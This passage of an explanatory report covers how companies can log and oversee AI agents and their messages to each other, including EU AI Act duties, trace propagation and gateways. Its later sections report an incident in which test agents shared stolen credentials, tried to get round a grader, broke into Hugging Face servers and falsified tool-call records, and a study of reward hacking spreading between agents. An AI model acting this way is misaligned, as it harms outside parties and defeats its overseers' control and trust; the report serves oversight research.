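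People who could provide oversight together may therefore be unable to do it alone. Mark Woods, a technical adviser at Splunk, told Palmer, "When agent observability is everyone's job, it becomes nobody's job." The problem is older than agents. ITOps Times reports that in a 2026 survey by SolarWinds, another monitoring vendor, 75% of respondents said poor coordination between IT teams hindered observability in general. Agents make the problem worse because the business has to judge whether an agent's action was right, even when every system worked.

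The people who approve an agent are also often not the ones who have to monitor it. In the EMA survey, chief information or technology officers approved deployments at 54.5% of organisations and security chiefs at 15.8%. The security team may have been consulted at many of the others, but it could not refuse. Giving it a veto can lead to more unsanctioned agents, which the review is meant to prevent, if reviews are slow. AWS found companies applying review processes designed for six-month projects to work that takes days, and some teams that would have to wait a month for permission stopped asking.

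For oversight, the privacy professionals' association IAPP asks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It says an organisational chart is not an oversight control. For the payment agent, the reviewer could be the finance manager, with the power to suspend the agent's credentials. The trigger could be any payment to an account that has not received money for six months or has changed recently. If the finance manager is away, the alert would go to the security officer on duty.

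This trigger would still miss an outdated account that the company used last month. Even when there is an owner, the company depends on somebody choosing the right trigger condition.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers agents as it does other AI systems, but most of its rules on logging and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds. The first are regulated products, or safety components of them, that need an outside safety assessment. The second are systems used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

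The Act divides the duties between the deployer and the provider, which is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, so deployers of other systems get less guidance than an investigator would want.

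Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a deployer need not keep logs of model calls that only its software vendor can see. Six months may also be too short if auditors discover a fault at the end of the year.

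The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, and override or reverse its output. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". The safe state matters for agents because stopping a payment agent after it orders a transfer but before it marks the invoice as paid might lead another agent to pay the invoice again.

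Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this requirement puts a disproportionate share of the responsibility on providers and is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the approval screen, but the deployer decides how many requests a clerk handles each day.

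Article 26 comes closest to requiring full oversight. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to its instructions, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

None of these four articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards.

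A high-risk system put into service before the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An agent's vendor may replace its model several times a year, and the amended article has no rule on whether that counts as a significant change. A company that relies on this exemption would have to track its vendors' updates.

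### American and joint official guidance

In the United States, NIST is working on how companies should identify agents and control their access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, describes a possible project. Biometric Update reports that the project would examine how to trace an agent's action to the agent's identity and then to the person who delegated the authority. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it would focus on agents inside companies that can already see and control them. It would therefore do little for a company that does not know which agents it has.

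The project has not produced a standard. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, describes the project as still collecting comments to determine its scope. (The centre now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper had "AI".) NIST's blog post already recommends the separate identities and short-lived credentials described earlier. It also mentions approved "flight plans", which are meant to reduce consent fatigue by letting a person accept a planned set of actions instead of answering a prompt at every step.

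The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance, written partly with agencies in four other countries, covers daily operation in more detail, including a trusted registry, live monitoring and a way to halt the agent. Like NIST's advice, it does not bind ordinary private companies.

### What an ordinary back-office agent needs

Paying suppliers is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the garden-furniture company has few duties under it. The table compares the company's invoice agents with an agent that ranks job applicants.

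| Measure | Agent that ranks applicants, from December 2027 | Invoice agents |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | Required (already in force) | Required (already in force) |
| Build in automatic logging | Required of the provider | Voluntary |
| Keep logs for six months | Required for logs under the company's control | Voluntary |
| Assign competent people to oversee the agent | Required | Voluntary |
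| Monitor the agent and suspend it if it presents a risk | Required | Voluntary |
| Have a person approve every action | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The duty in the first row applies to every deployer. Since July 2026 it has required companies to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but does not require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training for the finance officers who work with the payment agent would probably count.

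"Voluntary" here refers only to the AI Act. Data protection law still applies if the invoices contain personal data, as those from self-employed suppliers usually do. The company must also keep proper accounts, whether a clerk or an agent pays the bills. Banks and insurers face additional rules.

The company could take on more duties if the clerk copied the reading agent for the personnel department and set it to rank job applications. Under the Commission's non-binding draft guidelines, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties as well as its own. The company would then have to ensure that the agent had automatic logging and a stop control. The low-code platform would have to help with technical documentation, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Dividing the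 ranking among several agents would probably not avoid the rules, since the law firm Arthur Cox notes that the guidelines extend to linked agents whose actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the clerk did not tell IT, the company could be breaking the law without knowing that the agent existed.

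## Why communication between agents goes unseen

A company can name an overseer for every agent and still have nobody monitoring what the agents pass to each other through messages or shared files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote this framework for Australia's industry department.

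### What each channel records

| Channel | Example | Usual record without extra work | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off inside one framework | A coding agent starts three worker agents | Often nothing beyond the running program's memory | Whoever runs the framework |
| Message over A2A | The matching agent messages the payment agent | A task with its status, results and messages | Mainly the receiving agent's operator |
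| One agent called as another's tool | An agent calls "check supplier", which is itself an agent | At most an ordinary tool call | The caller's deployer |
| Shared files, tickets or memory | The reading agent adds a row to the table | The change and the account that made it, often not who read it | The operator of the storage system |
| Exchange between companies | A purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a price | Each company's own side | Each company separately |

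Agent frameworks, the software libraries used to build agents, can run several agents inside one program. A hand-off between them may then be just one function passing text to another, with no network traffic for a security tool to inspect. Wang and colleagues count a system as logging communication only if it records messages between agents, delegations or protocol exchanges. Records of an agent's own model and tool calls don't qualify. A log of the receiving agent's model calls may still include the text of a hand-off, since it is part of the model's input, but without a label showing that it came from another agent.

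An A2A message usually leaves more of a record. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a library for A2A servers, stores each task with its status, results and message history. The deployer determines how long these records last. The sample servers in Ghumare's guide keep tasks in the program's memory, so a developer who copies them loses every record when the program restarts. A server may also answer a simple request with a plain message instead of creating a task, so there is no task number to look up.

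When one agent calls another as a tool, the caller's log contains the arguments and the result. The entry for "check supplier" looks the same whether a database or another agent produced the answer. Even this entry may be missing. Developers added tracing to MCP's Python software in March 2026, but it records no spans until the user configures it (Kludex, 2026, *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*).

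Agents can communicate through shared files, tickets and memory without sending anything to each other. An agent's memory is also a poor substitute for a log. For example, *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting systems, describes "brokers", agents that pass tasks on to other agents. A broker's memory can hold the text of a conversation, but not the tool calls or their results. It keeps roughly the latest 200 messages, which expire after 24 hours unless the customer sets a longer period, up to 30 days.

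A company may not know when it is dealing with another company's agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to serve human customers may be talking to a customer's agent instead. The company would then have a full transcript but file it as a conversation with a person.

Companies do not yet seem to connect many agents on purpose. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that this was rare in mid-2026. The main exceptions were coding agents that start worker agents, and different employees' agents that interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A Salesforce survey of 1,050 IT leaders suggests that connected agents are more common. It found that 50% of agents worked in isolated silos, which implies that the other half belonged to a multi-agent system. However, Salesforce sells software for connecting agents, and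 respondents may have defined such systems loosely. If Reid and colleagues are right, shared files are one of the most common channels between agents today, and they also leave one of the poorest records of what was communicated.

### The 24.4% and the 48.9%

Gravitee's December 2025 poll also produced the best-known figure on communication between agents. According to nocode.tech, 24.4% of organisations have full visibility into it. The article describes this as seeing what agents "are saying to each other", while other accounts describe it as seeing *which* agents communicate. A company that keeps a complete record of which agents exchange messages, but doesn't store the messages, would meet only the second description.

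The remaining 75.6% are not necessarily in the dark, because the question was about full visibility. A firm with 37 agents, about the average in the same poll, has

37 × 36 ÷ 2 = 666

pairs of agents that could communicate. A careful technology chief who could account for 660 of them would have to answer no. The 24.4% may also be too high, since a respondent who logs every A2A message might claim full visibility without having thought about shared files.

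The other figure comes from Salt Security, which sells API protection. In early 2026 it surveyed 327 security professionals in technology, finance, healthcare, manufacturing and other industries (Salt Security, 2026). *The Era of Agentic Security is Here*, by Salt's head of product marketing, reports that 48.9% of organisations (160 respondents) are "entirely blind to machine-to-machine traffic" and later calls them "essentially blind to non-human traffic" (Schwake, 2026). "Blind" is probably Salt's paraphrase of a milder answer, since few security chiefs would describe themselves that way. The nocode.tech article also says that the same 49% cannot tell legitimate agents from malicious bots, but Salt has a separate figure for that, 48.3%, and the two groups may not be the same people.

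Machine-to-machine traffic is also different from communication between agents. Most of it existed before agents did, as when a payroll program sends salaries to the bank every month. In the payment agent's trace of invoice 2291, all five spans could involve API traffic, but only the message from the matching agent is communication between agents.

Monitoring API traffic can also miss communication between agents. Agents that hand work to each other inside one program make no API call to do so. When the reading agent leaves a table row for the matching agent, the API traffic consists of a write and a later read. A company could inspect both calls and not realise that one agent had sent another instructions on what to pay. Salt's 48.9% is therefore evidence that many companies monitor their software traffic poorly, but it is only weak evidence of how many would notice what agents send each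 other.

### Tools that watch people

*AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?* (Shapira, 2026) reviews the tools a security team typically already has. One kind monitors traffic between users and cloud services. An identity provider manages how people sign in. A SIEM, which searches logs from many systems for signs of an attack, relies on log formats it recognises. Suppose an agent reads a customer record in Salesforce and sends a summary to an agent in Slack, which posts it in a channel. Each platform may log its own part, but no tool connects the parts or records that customer data moved from Salesforce to Slack.

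Communication between agents is harder to see when companies don't give each agent its own identity. Quinn reports that only 22% of organisations in the Gravitee poll treated agents as independent identities. Most treated them as extensions of human users or as generic service accounts, which according to Gravitee leaves gaps in monitoring communication between agents. If two agents use the same clerk's login, a message between them looks like one the clerk sent to their own account.

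Shapira, who co-founded the security vendor Reco, also argues that a link between agents may exist only while a task runs. In the IBM observability system that Siddharth and colleagues built, for example, an orchestrator agent receives each request and applies keyword rules to decide where to send it. If no rule fits, a language model chooses from the other agents' cards. A security officer could learn from the design which agents a request *could* reach, but not which it did reach. Some agents are also created during the task. The nocode.tech article, citing the Gravitee poll, reports that 25.5% of deployed agents can create other agents. An agent that received a message may therefore be gone by the time anyone investigates.

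Such links often leave a record, but in a place where the security team doesn't look. An A2A server must authenticate every request, and it commonly stores the messages. Shapira writes that the links leave no lasting credential and no log entry of what the agents shared, which may be true of a hand-off inside a program but is too broad as a general claim.

### What A2A keeps private

The A2A protocol deliberately leaves out the inner workings of agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". A company can therefore delegate work to an agent that another vendor built in a different programming language, and the vendor can keep its methods private. Version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, still treats agents as opaque to each other.

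In A2A, the sender and the receiver can both log every message in full, so the protocol's opacity does not explain why a company would have no record of the messages between its agents. However, A2A alone does not show what happened between a request and the reply.

The protocol also keeps the identity of the user and the client out of a message's content, as A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains. The sender proves its identity in the headers, the lines of a web request that come before the content. A deployer that stores only the content therefore has no reliable way to tell who sent each message.

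### Where the trail breaks

An investigator who wants to follow a task from one agent to the next needs an identifier that both agents recorded. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, provides one in a short line of text called `traceparent`. This line contains a trace identifier that stays the same for the whole task, the identifier of the sender's current span, and a flag showing whether the sender is keeping its records. The receiver gives its own spans the same trace identifier and records the sender's span as their parent. Software can then assemble the spans of many agents into one tree.

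The receiving agent can continue the trace only if the sender includes the line. A2A's documentation says only that agents *should* pass it on in the request headers. If an agent leaves it out, it still complies with the protocol, and the receiving agent starts a new trace.

The receiver must also check the place where the sender put the trace context. In the A2A documentation, the trace context goes in the headers, but Splunk's tracing software sends it in the metadata of the A2A message. MCP uses a field called `_meta`. A receiver that checks only the headers will miss trace context sent elsewhere.

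Even when the trace context reaches the receiving agent, software inside that agent can lose it. In *Propagate open telemetry context to agent execution for consolidated tracing*, vietk, a user of A2A's Java software, found two independent traces for every request, one for the server that accepted the message and one for the agent's work. The server had passed the job to another part of the program without the trace context, so the trace broke with no second vendor or company involved.

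A2A's task numbers each cover only one conversation between two agents, so they are not a replacement. In a MuleSoft network, a client receives a task number when it sends a request to broker 1. If broker 1 delegates the work to broker 2, broker 2 creates a new number, which the client never sees. Only broker 1 holds the table that connects the two numbers. Four agents in a row produce three unrelated task numbers, and an investigator needs the tables from both agents in the middle to connect them.

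Each agent also tends to write its own log, even if one team built them all. In IBM's system, five of the six agents record their model and tool calls, each in a separate file. Siddharth and colleagues note that following a request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached, and that passing the trace context over A2A would let the request be followed directly. Other companies do much of this work by hand. According to Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 64.5% of respondents would need hours or days to determine everything a particular agent did yesterday, and 15.7% could do it in minutes. The question was about one agent, and following a task through several would presumably take longer.

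### One payment, three logs

Suppose the garden-furniture company receives invoice 2291 in two emails half a minute apart, one from the supplier and the other from an address nobody recognises. The reading agent adds two identical rows to the shared table, one for each email. The matching agent approves one row and rejects the other as a duplicate, and the payment agent sends 18,400 euros. The finance manager wants to know which email led to the payment.

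Each agent has kept a complete log of its own steps, including the values it read:

| Log | Its own identifier | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent, on the low-code platform | Run 5107 | 10:40:58 | Email from the supplier; wrote invoice 2291, 18,400 euros |
| Reading agent, on the low-code platform | Run 5108 | 10:41:27 | Email from an unknown address; wrote invoice 2291, 18,400 euros |
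| Matching agent, at the software vendor | Task 88-C | 10:41:40 | Read invoice 2291, 18,400 euros; approved it |
| Payment agent, on the company's servers | Span p1 | 10:41:46 | Received: invoice 2291 is in order; pay 18,400 euros |

An invoice number is normally enough to join such logs by hand, but here both rows contain the same number and the same amount. The times don't help either, since both rows were in the table before the matching agent read it. Nor do the names run 5107, run 5108 and task 88-C, because each was generated separately by its own system. The logs contain everything that each agent did, but the finance manager's question can't be answered from them.

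Now suppose the reading agent starts a trace for each email and writes its identifiers into two extra columns of the table. The matching agent copies them from the row it approves and sends the trace identifier, with its own last span, in the header of its message. Real trace identifiers have 32 characters, shortened here to four:

| Span | Event | Trace identifier | Parent span |
|---|---|---|---|
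| r4 | Reading agent writes the row from the supplier's email | 7c20 | r3 |
| s4 | Reading agent writes the row from the unknown address | a41f | s3 |
| m1 | Matching agent reads the row it later approves | a41f | s4 |
| m6 | Matching agent sends its message | a41f | m5 |
| p1 | Payment agent receives the message | a41f | m6 |

A search for a41f finds the whole chain. The payment came from p1, which followed m6, and the matching agent's work began with the row in s4, which came from the unknown address. The two new columns and the header don't show why the matching agent chose that row or whether the bank account was right.

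The table is harder to trace than a web request. Tracing software can add `traceparent` to the request automatically, but somebody has to design the table's extra columns and make both agents use them. The clerk's low-code platform might not expose its trace identifier, and the purchasing vendor would have to change the matching agent. Batches complicate tracing further because a span has only one parent. If the matching agent approves 40 rows at once and sends one message, that message has 40 origins. OpenTelemetry allows additional links between spans for such cases, but the developer has to create them.

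### Recording a message does not classify it

Agents often communicate in ordinary prose. The message in p1 contains a statement that the invoice is in order and an instruction to pay 18,400 euros. If the matching agent is allowed to check invoices but not to order payments, only the instruction is a problem. A log stores both as one piece of text, and a rule that searches for "pay" would also flag a warning not to pay.

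An A2A message can contain text, structured data, raw bytes or a web address. A log that stores only the address does not store the content at that address, which may have changed by the time an investigator opens it. Unless software fetches and saves a copy when the message is sent, the log will show that one agent sent something to another but not what it sent.

Omissions are even harder to detect in prose. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that names neither the departure airport nor the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city, even though every word in the log is correct.

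They recommend structured hand-offs, in which agents fill in a form with fixed fields. The booking agent would then see that the airport field was empty and ask for the airport, and monitoring software could find every hand-off with an empty field. The potential gain is large, because Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents, including withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. However, forms are less flexible, since the designer has to foresee what the agents will need to tell each other, and they don't guarantee that the information entered is true.

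### Passing the identifier along

Trace propagation is the easiest remedy where a company controls both agents, and the July 2026 revision of MCP makes it easier by fixing the names under which software sends trace context. Several software packages already sent trace context, but nothing guaranteed that they used the same names. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can now begin in the program that runs the agent, continue through an MCP server to whatever that server calls, and appear as one tree. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, expects the teams that run a company's infrastructure to share the work of operating these features with those who build the agents. That seems sensible, since no single developer naturally owns a trace that crosses five agents.

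Sampling can undo the benefit. Suppose three agents each keep a random 10% of their traces to save storage and decide independently. The chance that all three keep their part of the same task is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. If the first agent decides and the others obey the flag in `traceparent`, they keep one complete chain in ten. The same storage therefore yields a hundred times as many usable traces.

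Trace identifiers are also easy to forge. Any program that has seen one can copy it, so an attacker could attach false steps to a genuine trace. The identifiers show how steps relate if every participant is honest, but proving who acted requires credentials. Another risk comes from MCP's `baggage` field, which lets a sender attach extra details such as a customer number. Agents may forward those details with every later call, including calls to other companies.

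### Gateways

A gateway sits outside the agents and records the traffic between them. It can log each message in one format, verify the sender and block messages that break the rules. A2A's documentation highly recommends such software for agents that deal with other organisations and for those in large enterprises. Gravitee's gateway has separate components for model calls, MCP and A2A. The Paris transport operator RATP, a customer Gravitee quotes, says it is still preparing for communication between agents.

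In the invoice example, a gateway in front of the payment agent would log the matching agent's message even if the purchasing vendor shared nothing. It could also block payment instructions from agents that aren't authorized to give them.

If a company routed its agents' messages through a gateway to record them, all of those agents would depend on the gateway. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and so is every agent behind it, unless the company lets traffic bypass it unrecorded. A2A requires encrypted connections in production, so a gateway that reads messages has to decrypt them. The gateway would then hold the company's most sensitive exchanges, making it an obvious target for attackers.

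Gateways also miss communication that doesn't pass through them, which is the most serious objection to relying on them. Hand-offs inside one program never reach the network. Two agents on the same laptop can exchange a file without contacting any server. Employees can also connect agents through tools that nobody registered. In the Salt survey from the second half of 2026, 32.9% of respondents had found an unauthorised, shadow or misconfigured MCP server in the past year. A gateway covers all network traffic between agents only if the network blocks every other route, and it still misses exchanges that don't use the network.

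A company can put its databases and file stores behind the gateway as well. The gateway would then record that the reading agent wrote a row and that the matching agent read it seconds or days later. Software could infer a link from this, but many of the inferred links would be useless. If one agent updates a price list and 20 others consult it, the map gains 20 links, and an investigator has to work out which of them affected anything. For shared files, marking the item itself is more useful. Reid and colleagues suggest recording the provenance of shared items and separating what an agent generated from what somebody has verified. A row labelled "reading agent, unverified" would be more useful to the matching agent's overseer than a record of who opened the table.

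### An identity for every running copy

Companies often run many copies of one agent. Reid and colleagues treat each running copy, or instance, as a separate agent because it has its own context and may behave differently. If ten copies of the matching agent work through a backlog under one account, a log of their messages cannot show which copy sent each message. Current practice is far from fixing this. In the Strata-sponsored survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that the most common ways for agents to sign in were fixed API keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts.

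The remedy is to issue each copy a short-lived credential when it starts, with the name of the agent that started it. With 300 invoices a day and a new copy of all three agents for each, the garden-furniture company would issue 900 credentials every working day, which software can handle. The company also has to keep a register of which copy held each credential, even after the credentials expire, or nobody will be able to tell which copies the names in its logs refer to.

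Identities complement trace identifiers but don't replace them. In the two-email example, separate identities would have shown which copy of the reading agent wrote each row, but not which row the matching agent used.

### Logging the whole chain

Reid and colleagues call the underlying problem "distributed multi-agent state", meaning that information about what happened and why is spread over several agents, and no single record holds all of it. A log of the execution chain is meant to create that record. Every entry would need the trace identifier, the identity of the copy that acted, the agent that delegated the work, and the authority that agent passed on. Reid and colleagues class identity, logging and shared records as foundational controls, on which other safeguards depend.

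They also propose recording how each agent interpreted what it received. If the payment agent took "in order" to mean that a person had approved the invoice, the entry would show where the mistake began. This helps trace misunderstandings, but the agent's own model writes the interpretation, and models' accounts of their reasoning can leave out the real reason.

How much of the chain a company can log depends on who governs the agents in it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases. A company that governs all of its agents can impose one log format on them. Companies that share a platform have to agree on common rules. On the open internet there may be no agreement, and a company can do little more than check and record what arrives. The garden-furniture company's payment agent falls under the first case. For the matching agent, the company depends on the purchasing vendor, although Reid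 and colleagues would still count a rented agent as part of the company's own system.

*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional extension to A2A that is meant to carry the record across such boundaries. An agent's reply comes with a list of the steps that produced it, each marked as a call to a tool or to another agent, so a caller could tell whether "check supplier" is a database or another agent. If the second agent also supports the extension, its list can be nested inside the first agent's, and so on down the chain. But the list stops at any agent without the extension, and a vendor that chose A2A to keep its methods private has little reason to publish them with each reply.

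Another A2A extension, developed by Aion, is more modest. The caller sends its trace identifier, and the receiver uses it in its own records but returns no trace data with its answer, so the vendor reveals none of its methods. The two sets of records can be combined only if both sides send them to a shared system or exchange them later. The garden-furniture company would therefore need a contract requiring the vendor to keep its records and hand them over after a wrong payment.

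## What agents have done through exchanges nobody was watching

Recording what agents pass to each other takes money and effort, and it is worth doing only if those exchanges change what the agents do. Evidence from 2026 shows that they can. Someone who reads the messages may need to catch three different things:

- A harmful message contains something the receiving agent should not have, or an order it should not follow. A stolen password is an example, and a reader can often recognise it from the text alone.
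- A harmless-looking message does damage in combination with something else. Kleinman (2026), in *The "silent failures" hiding in AI agent teams*, describes a customer who wants software for 100,000 users. The sales agent and the engineering agent read "users" differently, one as registered accounts and the other as people online at once. Nothing in the message looks wrong unless the reader knows both interpretations.
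- A false statement passed on in good faith comes from an agent whose own input gave no sign of the error. If the reading agent misreads an amount and the matching agent repeats it, a reader needs the original invoice to notice.

### The message board and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

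On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used to install software, and left a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

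All three kinds of message appeared on the board. The request for ideas was harmless, but it opened the channel. On 10 July an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials for the others to use. Any reader would have recognised that post as harmful.

The false statement about the grader may have mattered most. Within hours the agents had worked out the codes that counted as proof of success. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the automated grader would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the codes and passed. The agent that started the board passed the claim to a newcomer with a larger budget, which then organised hundreds of agents to get round the supposed check. The attack grew out of this work. METR had software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, and 97 showed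 an interest in the grader.

The agents did correct other mistakes. Some had blamed memory shortages for a series of restarts, but dropped the theory when others reported restarts without any shortage. Their theory about the grader was much harder to test, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer.

The timing strongly suggests that messages drew agents into the attack on Hugging Face. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reproduced another's discovery and posted the result. METR had no comparison group of agents without a board, so it could not measure how many would have attacked on their own. It mentions only one agent that refused entirely because the activity was malicious.

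METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of their summaries were deliberately misleading.

### What people noticed, and when

OpenAI staff had seen agents use message boards before the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, and the disclosure comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

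| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy traffic crashed the shared service, and responders found that agents had gained control of it | OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July |
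| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It locked the agents out and disclosed the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led OpenAI to its own agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and disabled the board |

The June alert worked, and responders found the board. But OpenAI writes that a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Oversight failed more than monitoring did, because nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what the responders had seen.

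Monitoring failed on the new board that appeared on 8 July. The board stored every message, but OpenAI's next alert came 11 days later. Hugging Face noticed first, although it could see none of the messages. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company used language models to search its security records for suspicious combinations of events. Someone reading the board could have acted sooner, because the agents posted the credentials there about a day before they got into Hugging Face's servers.

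The board would have been hard to read, because the agents wrote in dense abbreviations. METR's staff struggled to interpret messages without a lot of context, and their six-day investigation used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. However, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it by matching the board with the transcripts.

The names on the board were less reliable. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

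METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had falsified the record of a tool call. All were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered output METR found in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. The earlier advice to trust tool calls over a model's written reasoning assumes that the agent cannot alter the log, so a record made by the bank or the database is safer.

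### How one accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the comparison groups that METR lacked. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models, fixing the design and predictions before each one. He gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. He told them not to write code to suit a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

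In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, usually with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. These results are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
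| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it then cheated. A company that marks a bad entry as rejected but leaves it where other agents can read it may have the same problem. Vaid has not tested whether deleting the entry helps.

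The code in the shared file was enough to lead agents to cheat, so someone monitoring only the team chat would have missed the cause. When the cheating agent recommended its approach in the chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing.

Communication did not cause all of the cheating. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

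The effect also depends on the model. With one accepted cheat in the shared file, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without it. For gpt-5.6-terra the shares were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't show that one supplier's models are safe in general.

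In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first programming problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

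The network result is weaker than it looks. No agent cheated in the 3,055 submissions on the second problem, so cheating spread on only one problem. Vaid also planted only one cheater in each network. Most of the neighbours who cheated therefore started during the experiment, and agents were not randomly assigned to have them as neighbours. The experiments that changed only the contents of the shared file are better evidence of cause. The total of 20,111 also overstates the number of separate agents because it counts an agent again in every round. About four fifths of the agents in that total used gpt-5.6-luna.

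### Ordinary errors between agents

Most failures in multi-agent systems involve no cheating. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The first version drew on five software frameworks and 150 tasks, and human experts labelled what went wrong, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

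*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown by type in which misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of failures. That is close to the third that Reid and colleagues attribute to miscoordination. But little of it concerns information lost at hand-offs:

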